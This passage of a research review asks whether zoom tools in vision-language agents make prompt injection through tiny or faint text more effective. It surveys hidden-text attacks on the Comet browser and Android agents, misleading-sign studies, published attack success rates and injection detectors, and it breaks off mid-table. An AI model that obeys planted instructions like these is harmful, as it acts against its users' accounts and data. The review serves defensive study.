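| That region, as a mosaic of coarse blocks | 12.67% | 17.33% |
| A random part of the picture | 23.67% | 25.67% |
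| A random part that left out the answer | 10.33% | 13.33% |

Blurred crops still showed roughly what was in the region but helped no more than having no tool, so the benefit came from fine detail. Random crops kept some of the benefit because a few happened to contain the answer. GPT-5.4 kept over half of its gain with random crops, and Gemini kept about a quarter. GPT-5.4 normally zooms three times as often as Gemini, so its random crops may have had more chances to include the answer. Similarly, an agent that crops eleven regions of a receipt may enlarge a planted sentence it wasn't looking for.

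The crop tool helped most with reading. On the 71 questions about text, the nine models' average accuracy rose from 11% to 38%, a gain of 27 points, compared with 12 points on questions about colour.

Models sometimes answered wrongly even with the whole target in a crop. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had the whole target in a crop in about 77% of their runs, but Gemini was right in 56% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 31%. GPT-5.4 therefore had the whole target in a crop and still gave a wrong answer in at least 45% of its runs. Some of those crops were probably too wide to enlarge the target much, since a crop covering a quarter of the picture counts if it contains the target. Qwen3-VL-235B got the target into a crop in only 20% of runs.

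An agent doing ordinary work would probably crop planted text less often than these models did, because their prompt told them to zoom whenever small details were unclear, and each question was about the target itself.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also gave three models many other image-processing tools alongside the crop tool, including some that raise contrast. Accuracy fell by 2 to 7 points in single runs, possibly because the extra choices made the search harder. The targets were small but not faint, so this doesn't show that contrast tools are useless on pale grey print.

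### Open models that do as well with the wrong crop

Two audits of open-weight models found much less benefit from zooming. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six such models on five benchmarks of fine visual detail. In one intervention, they replaced every crop during a run with one of the same shape from a random part of the same picture. The results below are for V\*, the benchmark of small details in photographs.

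| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Average number of real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 |

DeepEyes zoomed about once per question and did just as well when the crop showed something else. Thyme's result is weaker evidence because Thyme made only about one tool call for every ten questions, so there were few crops to remove.

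The last three models' scores collapsed, partly because the models often detected that a crop didn't match their request and called the tool again, until they reached the limit of 12 calls without answering. Mini-o3 hit that limit in 85% of runs. The researchers then repeated the test and forced the models to answer at the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B's score recovered to 73.0%, but Mini-o3's reached only 36.6%. Qwen3-VL-8B was still 11 points below its score with no tool, so the wrong crops seem to have misled it.

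A finer test changed one crop at a time. At any point in a run, let g be the probability the model gives to the right answer minus the probability it gives to the likeliest wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured g after the real crop and again after a random one, with everything before the crop unchanged. They call the difference Visual Evidence Gain:

VEG = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

For DeepEyes, g rose by 0.41 after a real crop and by 0.36 after a random one, so most of the increase came from making the call rather than from the content of the crop. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average VEG across all calls was 0.20. In 64% of calls, g was already above 0.95 before the model zoomed, and the crop added almost nothing. In the remaining calls, the average VEG was 0.55, which is a large effect given that g is zero when a model is undecided between two answers.

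The other audit looked at training. Developers usually teach a model to zoom by reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding it for correct final answers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two Qwen models this way. At 21 points during training, they tested each model on six benchmarks, both with the crop tool and without it. The improvement in accuracy with the tool then splits exactly into two parts:

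improvement with the tool = improvement without the tool + change in the tool's benefit

Most of the improvement was in the first part, so the models had mainly become better at answering without zooming. To examine the second part, Ma and colleagues separated questions that the models got right only with the tool from questions that they got wrong only with it. Training mostly reduced the errors that the tool caused, such as wrong answers after a needless zoom. It did little to help the models use the tool to correct answers that they got wrong on their own.

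This result is compatible with *VisualNeedle* because it concerns the change in the tool's benefit during training, not the size of that benefit. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 50% without the tool and 60% with it before training, and 65% and 75% afterwards. Crops raise accuracy by 10 points both times, so training has not increased the tool's benefit.

### Why the findings differ

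The random-crop results for DeepEyes are harder to reconcile with *VisualNeedle*, where false crops sharply lowered the scores of both models tested. The two studies used different questions and models, and both differences affect the results.

Chen, Liu and colleagues repeated their black-crop test on V\* and on HR-Bench, another benchmark from the audits. The nine models answered 76% to 87% of the V\* questions correctly with black crops, compared with 92% to 97% with real ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored 84% with black crops and 86% with real ones on HR-Bench, but 13% with black crops and 48% with real ones on VisualNeedle. The difference must come from the questions, because the models and the intervention were the same.

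It is less clear which features of the questions matter. Resolution alone can't be the reason, since the HR-Bench pictures average 39 megapixels and the VisualNeedle pictures only 7. The VisualNeedle pictures are more crowded, with about twice as many separate regions as the V\* pictures by an automatic count. V\* is also multiple choice, and the models got 32% to 46% of its questions right without seeing the picture. VisualNeedle has open answers, and its questions are about details selected so that nobody could make them out at a glance. Any of these differences could make crops more necessary on VisualNeedle.

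*ViRA* is a better test of target size. Each of its 762 sets has three versions of one photograph that differ only in a small object, such as a phone, a calculator or a TV remote in a woman's hand. The object spans at most 13 pixels when the photograph is shrunk to one megapixel. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for all three versions, so always guessing "smartphone" earns nothing. With every image capped at one megapixel, Qwen3.5-9B solved 2.2% of the sets without a zoom tool and 26.2% with one. Under the same cap, the tool raised its accuracy on V\* from 74.9% to 83.8%. The two scores are not on the same scale, but they suggest that cropping helps when the target is tiny, even if the picture is not unusually crowded.

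Some models gain nothing from a crop tool even on hard questions. DeepEyes, with its own zoom tool, solved 2.9% of the sets in *ViRA* at one megapixel. On VisualNeedle, it scored 9.00% without the tool and 7.67% with it. In one run, DeepEyes looked at the version of the photograph with the TV remote, zoomed in on the whole remote, and wrote that the enlarged image confirmed a smartphone. Given the same crop in a new conversation, it correctly answered "TV remote". The model could therefore read the crop, but in the first run it kept to the answer it had expected.

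A model's general strength is a poor guide to how well it uses crops. Qwen3-VL-235B gained only 3 points from the tool on VisualNeedle, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B gained 12 on VisualProbe, another test of visual search. The gains aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks differ, but they show that size doesn't guarantee good use of crops. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got the target into a crop equally often, but Gemini gained more than twice as much from the tool.

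These findings are consistent if a crop matters only when the full image lacks the needed detail and the model revises its answer based on the crop. An attacker who uses tiny text deliberately meets the first condition. A model like DeepEyes may often fail to meet the second, which might lead it to ignore planted instructions as well as useful evidence. This is speculative, because a model that overlooks an object contradicting its guess might still notice a sentence addressed to it.

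### Text that is readable only in a crop

*ZoomGain* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around the gap between what a model can read in a crop and what it can read in the whole view. Of its 1,000 questions, 434 ask for a piece of text. To create the questions, one model described the same region twice, first in the whole picture with the region marked and then in a crop. Another model turned a detail that appeared only in the second description into a question. The researchers kept the question only if Qwen3-VL-235B and Kimi-K2.6 each answered it correctly from the crop at least six times out of ten.

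They then gave 28 models the questions along with the whole image. Four of these were agents that used their own zoom tools, and the other 24 could not zoom. The scores below, from 0 to 100, are for the English versions of the text questions. A transcription with small errors earned partial credit, and a poor one earned none.

| Model, without a zoom tool | Score on text |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.7 |
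| Claude Opus 5 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.0 |

Qwen3-VL-235B is the most informative case because it is the only model in the table with crop results to compare. It had answered each of these questions correctly from the crop at least 60% of the time, but it scored 48.0 from the whole picture.

These scores don't show how often models would miss text on ordinary screens or receipts. Shen and colleagues chose details that one model had left out of its description of the whole picture, so the gap is probably wider than it would be for text picked at random. The model may also have left out some words it could read, because it was asked to describe the region, not transcribe it.

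Finding the text is also difficult. A question about the whole picture had to specify which bottle it meant instead of just saying "the bottle", as a question about the crop could. At least 13% of the transcriptions that lost credit reproduced other text from the scene. A crop would have removed most of that other text, whereas enlarging the whole picture might not have prevented those errors.

The text questions in *VisualNeedle* are a better guide to the effect of switching on the tool, since the same models answered the same questions with and without it and chose their own crops. The rise from 11% to 38% on these questions was also measured on text that people had selected for being hard to see. The ZoomGain scores are further evidence that switching zoom off doesn't stop a strong model from reading small text, because the best models read most of the text in ZoomGain without a zoom tool.

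### Jailbreaks after an image-tool call

The earlier experiments measure whether a model finds and reads something. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether using an image tool changes whether a model complies with harmful requests. The experiment used 202 requests from MM-SafetyBench, which pairs each request with an image designed to help it past the model's safety training. In one condition, the model received the request straight away. In another, it first solved a harmless visual puzzle, calling an image tool and receiving the result. An attack counted as successful if another language model judged the final answer unsafe.

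The tool call made attacks less successful. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack success rate fell from 36.1% (73 of 202 requests) to 23.8% (48 requests). The rate fell on all seven models tested. The largest relative drop was 52%, on Gemma-3-12B (from 45.0% to 21.8%), and the smallest was 17%, on Llama-4-Scout (from 41.6% to 34.7%).

The researchers varied what came before the request to find out which part of the exchange mattered. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-235B.

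| What came before the harmful request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.1% |
| A text-only exchange, normal version | 38.1% |
| A text-only exchange, harmful version | 35.6% |
| An image-tool call with its real result | 23.8% |
| The same, with a harmless picture as the result | 24.8% |
| The same, with a blank or noisy picture | 25.7% |
| The same, with an unsafe-looking picture | 26.2% |

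An earlier text exchange had no effect, but a tool call helped almost equally whatever image it returned. The four tool conditions differ by at most five requests, which could easily be chance. Similarly, in the VEG test, making a call changed DeepEyes's answer more than the crop's content did.

Tian and colleagues suggest that a tool call shifts the model's internal state towards safer answers. In their account, each state has a safety score, and the model answers unsafely if the score is below some threshold. A tool call that adds the same positive amount to every score therefore can't raise the rate of unsafe answers. The researchers support their claim that tool calls do add such an amount by measuring and altering the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B.

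These results do not show that zoom tools protect agents from prompt injection, because the harmful request came from the user and the model could resist it by recognising that the content was dangerous. That caution might not help against a planted instruction that looks harmless, such as one to change an amount on an expense form.

The model also never cropped the adversarial image, which arrived only with the final request, after the tool call was over. The puzzle used a different picture. The tool therefore couldn't make anything in the attack easier to read. At most, the experiment is evidence about how likely a model is to obey what it has already read.

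Even if that chance fell by as much for injected text, the benefit could be small compared with the effect of reading more text. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, zooming raised the rate of harm from 0.25% to 1.96%. Cutting obedience by a third, as on Qwen3-VL-235B, would lower the 1.96% to about 1.3%, which is still about five times the rate without zoom.

### The missing test of prompt injection

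None of these studies compared prompt injection with the zoom tool on and off, so any estimate of how much the tool raises an attack's success rate is an inference.

A direct test would switch the tool on and off while keeping the screens, the user's requests and the injected text the same. The results would be hard to interpret on their own, because the black-crop results show that having a tool can alter a model's behaviour even when the crops contain nothing. A third condition could solve this by returning real crops with the injected text painted over. Comparing intact crops with painted ones would show the effect of exposing the text, while comparing painted crops with no tool would show the effect of zooming itself, including any added caution of the kind Tian and colleagues found.

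The researchers would also need to record whether each crop covered the text, and test in separate runs whether the model could transcribe it. Otherwise, a low attack success rate wouldn't show whether the agent missed the text, couldn't read it or didn't follow it. Harmful actions may be rare in all conditions, so reliably distinguishing the illustrative rates of 0.25% and 1.96% would take roughly 600 runs in each condition, about twice the number of questions in VisualNeedle.

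## Attacks and tests on working agents

Researchers have not run that comparison, but they have attacked agents that can open pages, tap buttons and run commands. These tests show how often agents act on text that a person can't see or barely notices. The agents in the browser and phone attacks below worked from ordinary screenshots and had no zoom tool, so any conclusions about zooming are inferences.

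### Faint text in the Comet browser

The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can act on websites, and users can ask it about screenshots they take of a page. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that these screenshots could deliver an attack. They hid instructions in an image as text so faint that a person would hardly notice it. When the user took a screenshot of the page, the assistant read the text and treated it as a command to use its browser tools.

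The assistant acts with the user's logins. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but that protection doesn't help when the assistant moves between the sites. Instructions hidden in a picture could therefore make the assistant access a private account, as in the Gemini CLI attack.

Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated the attack but gave no success rate. They also couldn't tell whether the model read the image directly or a separate text-recognition program passed it the words, because Comet's code isn't public. The difference matters to defenders because a filter that inspects only the picture could miss words that another program has already extracted.

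Another browser in their tests, Fellou, somewhat resisted hidden instructions but treated visible ones as trusted. Asking Fellou to open a page was enough for the page's text to reach the model and override the user's request. Hiding the text helps keep the user from noticing it but doesn't make the agent more likely to follow it.

Brave reported the Comet flaw on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October without mentioning a fix. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* doesn't mention one either, though it quotes Perplexity saying it had fixed an earlier flaw, which Brave disclosed in August. On 22 October, Perplexity's security team called malicious prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry.

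Perplexity later introduced a broader defence called BrowseSafe. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, it treats all web content as untrusted. A fast classifier checks the content, and a larger model takes over when the classifier is unsure. BrowseSafe can stop faint text in a screenshot only if the classifier receives the same words as the assistant.

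Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before the browser's launch, and the test gave it evidence of the general problem. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail account. Trail of Bits says the attacks work because agents fail to treat outside content as untrusted, which is close to Brave's diagnosis.

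### Text that is covered for the person but not in the screenshot

A phone draws its screen in a rectangular block of memory called the frame buffer, and a screenshot copies that block. The display's rounded corners cut off some of the pixels, and the front camera covers others. Text in those places can be sharp in the screenshot even though the person holding the phone can't see it.

A crop could therefore enlarge text under a camera, unlike text behind another window, which has no pixels in the screenshot.

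The hidden space is small. A corner with radius R cuts off an area of

(1 − π/4) × R².

On a Google Pixel 4, where R is 132 pixels, that is about 3,700 pixels per corner. The four corners together make up 0.6% of the screen, enough room for a few short words.

In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) put a short, harmless command in such a corner and tested five open-source agents that control an Android phone from a computer: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. All five recognised the command. The attack requires the user to have installed a malicious app with permission to draw over other apps.

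The same permission lets an app cover the whole screen with an almost transparent layer of text. If the layer's opacity is α, each pixel of a letter becomes

(1 − α) × original colour + α × text colour.

For black text on white, an opacity of 2% changes the brightness by about 5 steps out of 255. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each model could extract a harmless phrase, with 20 trials at each opacity.

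| Model | 2% opacity | 5% opacity | 8% to 20% opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GLM-4V | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

These are reading rates, not attack success rates, because the phrase contained no instruction. The researchers took the 5% limit for human vision from earlier work and didn't test it on people.

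In Chen and colleagues' contrast experiment, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 stopped working at the lowest contrast. Low contrast alone may not have made the text unreadable, because Zhang and colleagues' models could read extremely faint text without enlargement or contrast stretching. However, Chen and colleagues tested different models, and their letters may have been smaller.

Zhang and colleagues showed one complete attack, on AppAgent. Faint text on the screen told the agent to wait before taking its next screenshot. A malicious app used the delay to alter the saved screenshot file before the agent fetched it. The agent then copied text from the altered image into a command, and part of that text ran on the computer controlling the phone. The researchers ran a harmless command, but they could have run almost any other.

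The last step relied more on careless programming than on vision, because AppAgent passed the model's text to the computer's command line without sanitizing it. In separate tests of that weakness, an injected command started a program on the computer in all 20 trials against each of four agents. Open-AutoGLM resisted the injection because it encodes text before sending it. MobA was immune to the altered screenshots because it streams each image directly to the computer instead of saving it on the phone.

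Asking the user to confirm risky actions may not help if the model decides which actions are risky, since planted text can make a dangerous step look routine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary software decide instead, based on the action itself. They also suggest raising the contrast of screenshots before the model receives them, which would make faint text either obvious or unreadable. But if the text becomes obvious only to the model, this may help the attacker.

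### A decoy button under the camera

Li and colleagues measured whether agents act on faint text. They modified 13 Android apps by placing a decoy button under the front camera and faint text in the status bar beside it. The text gave the agent a reason to tap the button, such as a claim that the app needed some step before it would work. An attack counted as a success if the agent tapped the decoy within five steps in at least two of three runs.

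The study's headline success rate is 67.2%, but three of its five agents read only a text description of the interface. AppAgent is the clearest test of vision because it relies on screenshots alone, while M3A uses both text and screenshots. The table gives both agents' success rates in the running apps.

| Agent and model | Standard tasks | The same tasks reworded | New tasks the app supports | Tasks the app can't do |
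|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppAgent, Qwen3.5-Flash | 84.2% | 56.2% | 59.7% | 70.8% |
| AppAgent, GPT-4o | 80.8% | 61.0% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| M3A, Qwen3.5-Flash | 75.0% | 77.2% | 86.4% | 83.1% |
| M3A, GPT-4o | 90.9% | 87.7% | 98.5% | 86.8% |
| M3A, Gemma 4 E4B | 80.6% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 75.7% |

These rates are high for text that the attacker fixed before knowing the user's request. The researchers had tuned the wording on other tasks in the same apps, which probably raised the rates. The decoy was also harmless. An agent may well be more suspicious of an instruction to send someone's data to a stranger, which departs further from the user's task than tapping a button that supposedly unlocks an app.

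The attack did not depend on one phone's design. When the researchers varied the size, shape and position of the camera area, the attack succeeded 65% to 79% of the time against AppAgent and 68% to 85% of the time against M3A. This test used fixed screens and counted only the agent's first action.

Some attacks that worked on fixed screens failed in the running apps. For the agents that used vision, the researchers attributed 63.8% of these failures to the agent not recognising the planted content, and another 18.8% to the agent recognising it but choosing a legitimate button. A zoom tool might let more of these attacks succeed by making the planted content readable, if the agent cropped the status bar.

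In the researchers' logs, small models such as Gemma 4 E4B also often ignored the faint text, possibly because heavy shrinking or compression had blurred it. The researchers suggest shrinking or smoothing screenshots as a defence, but warn that this could hurt ordinary performance. A zoom tool that captures the cropped region from the display again would undo that defence for that region. This is an inference from how such tools work.

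People are much less likely to notice the text. Of the 186 participants who completed a questionnaire, 37.1% couldn't see it even after the researchers told them where to look. At six times magnification, which doesn't increase contrast, 35.5% still reported seeing nothing.

More reasoning didn't protect the agent either. Li and colleagues tested the text-only agent AutoDroid with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at four levels of reasoning effort. On tasks the apps supported, the attack's success rate rose from 43.3% at the lowest level to 79.1% at the highest. They suggest that a model that reasons for longer may repeatedly treat the planted text as evidence. The test used no images, so the effect might differ for text in a screenshot.

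### Signs that an agent should obey

An agent can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction it sees. A delivery robot should stop at a "road closed" sign even if its user told it to drive on, and an expense agent should notice a stamp marking a receipt as cancelled. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* uses the term "trust boundary confusion" for the difficulty of telling such signs from ones made by an attacker. This is hard because an agent can't tell from the pixels alone who wrote a sign or what authority that person had.

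The researchers classify a sign as helpful or misleading by its effect on the agent. A helpful sign leads to a plan that follows safety rules, even if the plan departs from the user's request. A misleading sign leads the agent away from what the user wanted or into danger. An agent can therefore fail by ignoring helpful signs or by obeying misleading ones.

They tested seven models in two settings. In the first, an agent wrote small programs to edit pictures. Helpful text included a copyright notice, while misleading text asked for a different edit or task. In the second, an agent planned the actions of a household robot. A helpful notice might warn that the microwave was out of use, and a misleading one might tell the robot to drop what it was holding. The main tests used 250 editing cases and 100 robot cases, with the text drawn directly on the picture.

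An agent counted as following a sign if its plan was closer to the sign's instruction than to the user's. This is a looser standard than the exact tool call that Chen and colleagues required, and the agent didn't have to carry out the plan.

The researchers' defence divides the work among three model calls. An observer lists all the text and symbols in the picture. A judge compares them with the user's request and labels them helpful or misleading. A planner then follows the sign if the judge labelled it helpful, or the user if the judge labelled it misleading. The researchers also tested the observer without the judge.

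| Model | Misleading signs followed, no defence | Helpful signs followed, no defence | Misleading signs followed, observer only | Misleading signs followed, full defence | Helpful signs followed, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 36.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 29.1% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
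| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Without a defence, most models ignored nearly all signs. GPT-5 followed no misleading signs, but it also followed fewer than 4% of the helpful ones, so it appeared resistant mostly because it ignored signs of both kinds.

The observer-only column is the most relevant to zooming. In the paper's figures, this step reduced misleading behaviour only for GPT-4o, although the paper describes it as moderately suppressing such behaviour. The other six models followed more misleading signs once the observer had written the text out, and Gemini's rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0%. A crop also draws the model's attention to text, so it might make the model more likely to obey text it could already read. The comparison is limited because a crop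 leaves the text as an image, while the observer transcribed it, and because these models are now old.

Adding the judge brought the rates down again. The judge also did much better than a simple filter that removed every embedded instruction. In tests on GPT-4o, the filter blocked all the signs, both misleading and helpful.

Wording also mattered. GPT-4o followed 7.8% of plainly worded misleading signs. The rate rose to 28.7% when the text also claimed that the original task was finished and told the model to ignore earlier instructions. Adding warnings and symbols to that text lowered the rate to 4.7%, perhaps because the message became too long. The full defence cut the 28.7% rate to 0.7%, but it was far less effective against adversarial noise computed for the Qwen model, where misleading attacks still succeeded 56.2% of the time, down from 94.2%. Simple JPEG compression reduced that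 rate to 3.6%.

These averages don't capture a weakness in the design. When the judge labels a sign helpful, the planner follows it and sets the user's request aside. An attacker who can make a planted sentence sound like a company's accounting rule might gain complete control of that step. The researchers argue that fooling both the observer and the judge is harder than fooling one model. But the observer is supposed to pass on everything it reads, so the real obstacle to injected text is the judge. The seven styles of wording came from known techniques, and the attackers did not revise them to get past the defence.

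A few demonstrations used more realistic scenes. A robot arm running on GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint until the researchers added their defence. In a simulated drone landing, a Qwen model chose a roof with people on it because an added sign labelled the roof safe. With a defence added, the model compared the sign with the people in the picture and chose another roof. None of these agents had to enlarge the text to read it.

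### Instructions on working web pages

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) studies the same question on computers. Its 306 test cases are based on five widely used web platforms. Each case is an interactive version of a site with a malicious instruction visible to the agent on the page. Because the pages respond to the agent's actions, the test can show how an attack continues after the model's first answer, which a single fixed image can't show.

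The benchmark covers agents that control only a browser and agents that control a whole computer, where attacks could also damage the user's files. On some platforms, the attacks deceived browser agents in up to 100% of runs and computer agents in up to 51%. Warnings in the system prompt helped only a little.

These are the worst results on particular platforms, not averages. They are still far above the roughly 4% of cases in which Zhao and colleagues' web agents acted on text hidden by a texture. The tests differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to hiding the text, but an attack has a better chance when the agent can read the text easily. *VPI-Bench* mainly tests whether agents obey injected instructions, so it doesn't measure how much a crop would help an attacker who uses tiny print.

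### Injection rates published by the laboratories

AI companies test their own models against prompt injection and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. The rates below come from news and blog accounts of those tests. They are not directly comparable, because each depends on how persistent the attacker was, what tools the agent had and what safeguards surrounded the model.

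| System and test | Did the attacker adapt? | Safeguards | Zoom tool | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Not specified | Off | Not specified | 23.6% |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Not specified | On | Not specified | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, 1 attempt | Yes | Off | Not specified | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, 200 attempts | Yes | Off | Not specified | 78.6% |
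| Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, 200 attempts | Yes | On | Not specified | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | 3.77% |

The Chrome figures, which PPC Land reports, come from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Anthropic's added safeguards roughly halved the success rate.

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from SuperAlign's blog post *Claude Opus prompt injection*, which attributes them to Anthropic's tests with Shade, an automated attacker that adapts its attempts. In these tests, the success rate depended heavily on the number of attempts. It also depended on the type of agent, since the same post reports a rate of 0% for a restricted coding agent, even after 200 attempts without safeguards.

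If every attempt on the screen agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 would work is

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰⁰,

which is almost exactly 100%. The actual figure was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. The test may also have been small, because 78.6% and 57.1% are what 11 and 8 successes out of 14 would give. If so, safeguards stopped the attacker in only three more scenarios.

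OpenAI's rates are lower, but they are averages over its test environments and do not isolate agents that read screenshots. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks, which hide instructions in outside material, succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Sol was much more resistant to direct attacks, failing on only about 0.05% of those OpenAI generated with a model trained to find weaknesses.

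An attacker who can practise on the target can succeed often even if the average attack success rate in a company's own tests is low. Chen and colleagues, for example, reached a 47% success rate against the earlier GPT-5.5.

Newer models seem to resist injection better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, though its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two earlier Claude models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for the next release, describes further improvement against indirect injection. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

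A better score on one of these tests isn't enough to determine the risk from fine print. If the injected text in a company's test is easy to read, the result mainly reflects whether the agent obeys and whether its action goes through, which is o × a in the formula for harm. To estimate the risk from fine print, a developer would still have to multiply that result by the chance that the agent reads the fine print.

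Suppose the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol applied to text the agent always reads. At the invented reading rates used earlier (5% without zoom and 39.2% with it), the receipt's fine print would cause harm about 0.2% of the time without zoom and 1.5% of the time with it.

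## Tests of detectors, and the resolution at which they look

A detector could lower those rates by flagging the receipt's fine print before the agent acts on it. It would have to receive the text at a legible size and recognise it as an attack. Researchers have mostly tested recognition, using text that anyone could read. The image sizes in the detectors' designs still give a good idea of which ones could read fine print.

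### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors convert an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and classify the list. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, built one from CLIP ViT-B/32, a widely used image encoder. If e is the embedding, the detector computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

and flags the image if p is above 0.93. Training sets the weights w and the offset b. The training images were 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 malicious images from an earlier study, none of them attacks on web agents.

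A developer can also ask a vision-language model whether an image contains an injected prompt. Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and the open-weight model LLaVA-1.5-7B, and then with a version of LLaVA they had trained further on images from the same two sources. They also tested an older method, JailGuard, which asks a model to describe several altered copies of an image and flags the image if the descriptions differ too much.

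Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, avoid large models by combining text extraction with a statistic of the image. If g is the size of the brightness change at a pixel, the statistic is the variance of g over the whole screenshot:

φ = mean(g²) − (mean g)²

Crowded web pages have a high φ, and the paper's two harmless examples score about 17,000. Malicious content tends to make a page smoother, so SnapGuard treats any φ below 4,450 as suspicious. Du and colleagues chose that threshold to limit false alarms to 5%.

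SnapGuard also runs Tesseract, a text-recognition program, on the screenshot and on a copy in which it has inverted the near-white pixels. A white background turns black in the copy, so pale grey text slightly too dark to be inverted stands out. SnapGuard then searches the extracted words for patterns such as link invitations, requests for passwords and attempts to override the task. Without the inverted copy, the share of attacks it caught fell from 66% to 57%. But text pale enough to count as near-white is inverted along with the background and gains no contrast. SnapGuard would therefore probably miss some of the nearly transparent phone overlays that models read reliably.

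In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, to detect injections. WARD receives the user's task, the screenshot and text from the page's HTML. It produces a short analysis, the attacker's likely goal, the location of the injected text and a verdict. The main training set has about 177,000 samples, half of them harmless. Further training covered text aimed at the detector itself, such as a fake verdict, and text that an attacker model had rewritten until it got past WARD.

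*DE-FIVE* looks for adversarial noise instead of readable text. Part of its score comes from the ratio

H = E_high / E_low,

where E_low is the energy in the image's coarsest patterns and E_high is the energy in all the others. The detector combines this with a measure of how the energy is spread across the spectrum. It also hides 99% of the image in 50 random ways, measures how the embedding changes, and compares the change with the average for 32 known attacks.

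On LLaVA-1.6, DE-FIVE scored a malicious image higher than a harmless one about 95% of the time. The prompt injection test had only 25 harmless images, so a single false alarm would have meant a false alarm rate of 4%. The method is unlikely to single out a planted sentence, because ordinary on-screen text adds energy to the fine patterns just as small planted print does.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes DeAction, a guard that checks the agent's actions instead of the page. DeAction receives the screenshot, the user's task, a summary of earlier steps and the agent's proposed action. If the action doesn't fit the task, DeAction holds it back and returns feedback so the agent can correct it.

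Anthropic's classifiers scan the results of its computer use tools, presumably including zoom images. In 2025, when the classifiers flagged a screenshot, they steered Claude to ask the user for confirmation before acting, according to Anthropic's *computer use*. Claude now checks the instruction's source itself. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn this protection off. Anthropic says it scans all untrusted content that enters the model's context in Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's own files.

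### How large small text is when it reaches a detector

WARD and SnapGuard have no fixed image size. Cao and colleagues train and test WARD on screenshots at their original resolution, and SnapGuard processes the raw screenshot. The other detectors are limited by the image sizes their underlying models use. CLIP ViT-B/32 normally takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, and LLaVA-1.5 takes 336 × 336. OpenAI's high-detail rule for GPT-4o shrinks a 4K screenshot to about 1365 × 768.

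The table applies these sizes to a letter 12 pixels high on a 4K screen. The last column is for the 800 × 450 crop used earlier, which the application enlarges to 1429 × 804 before the detector receives it.

| Detector | Image it processes | Letter height, whole screen | Letter height, crop |
|---|---|---|---|
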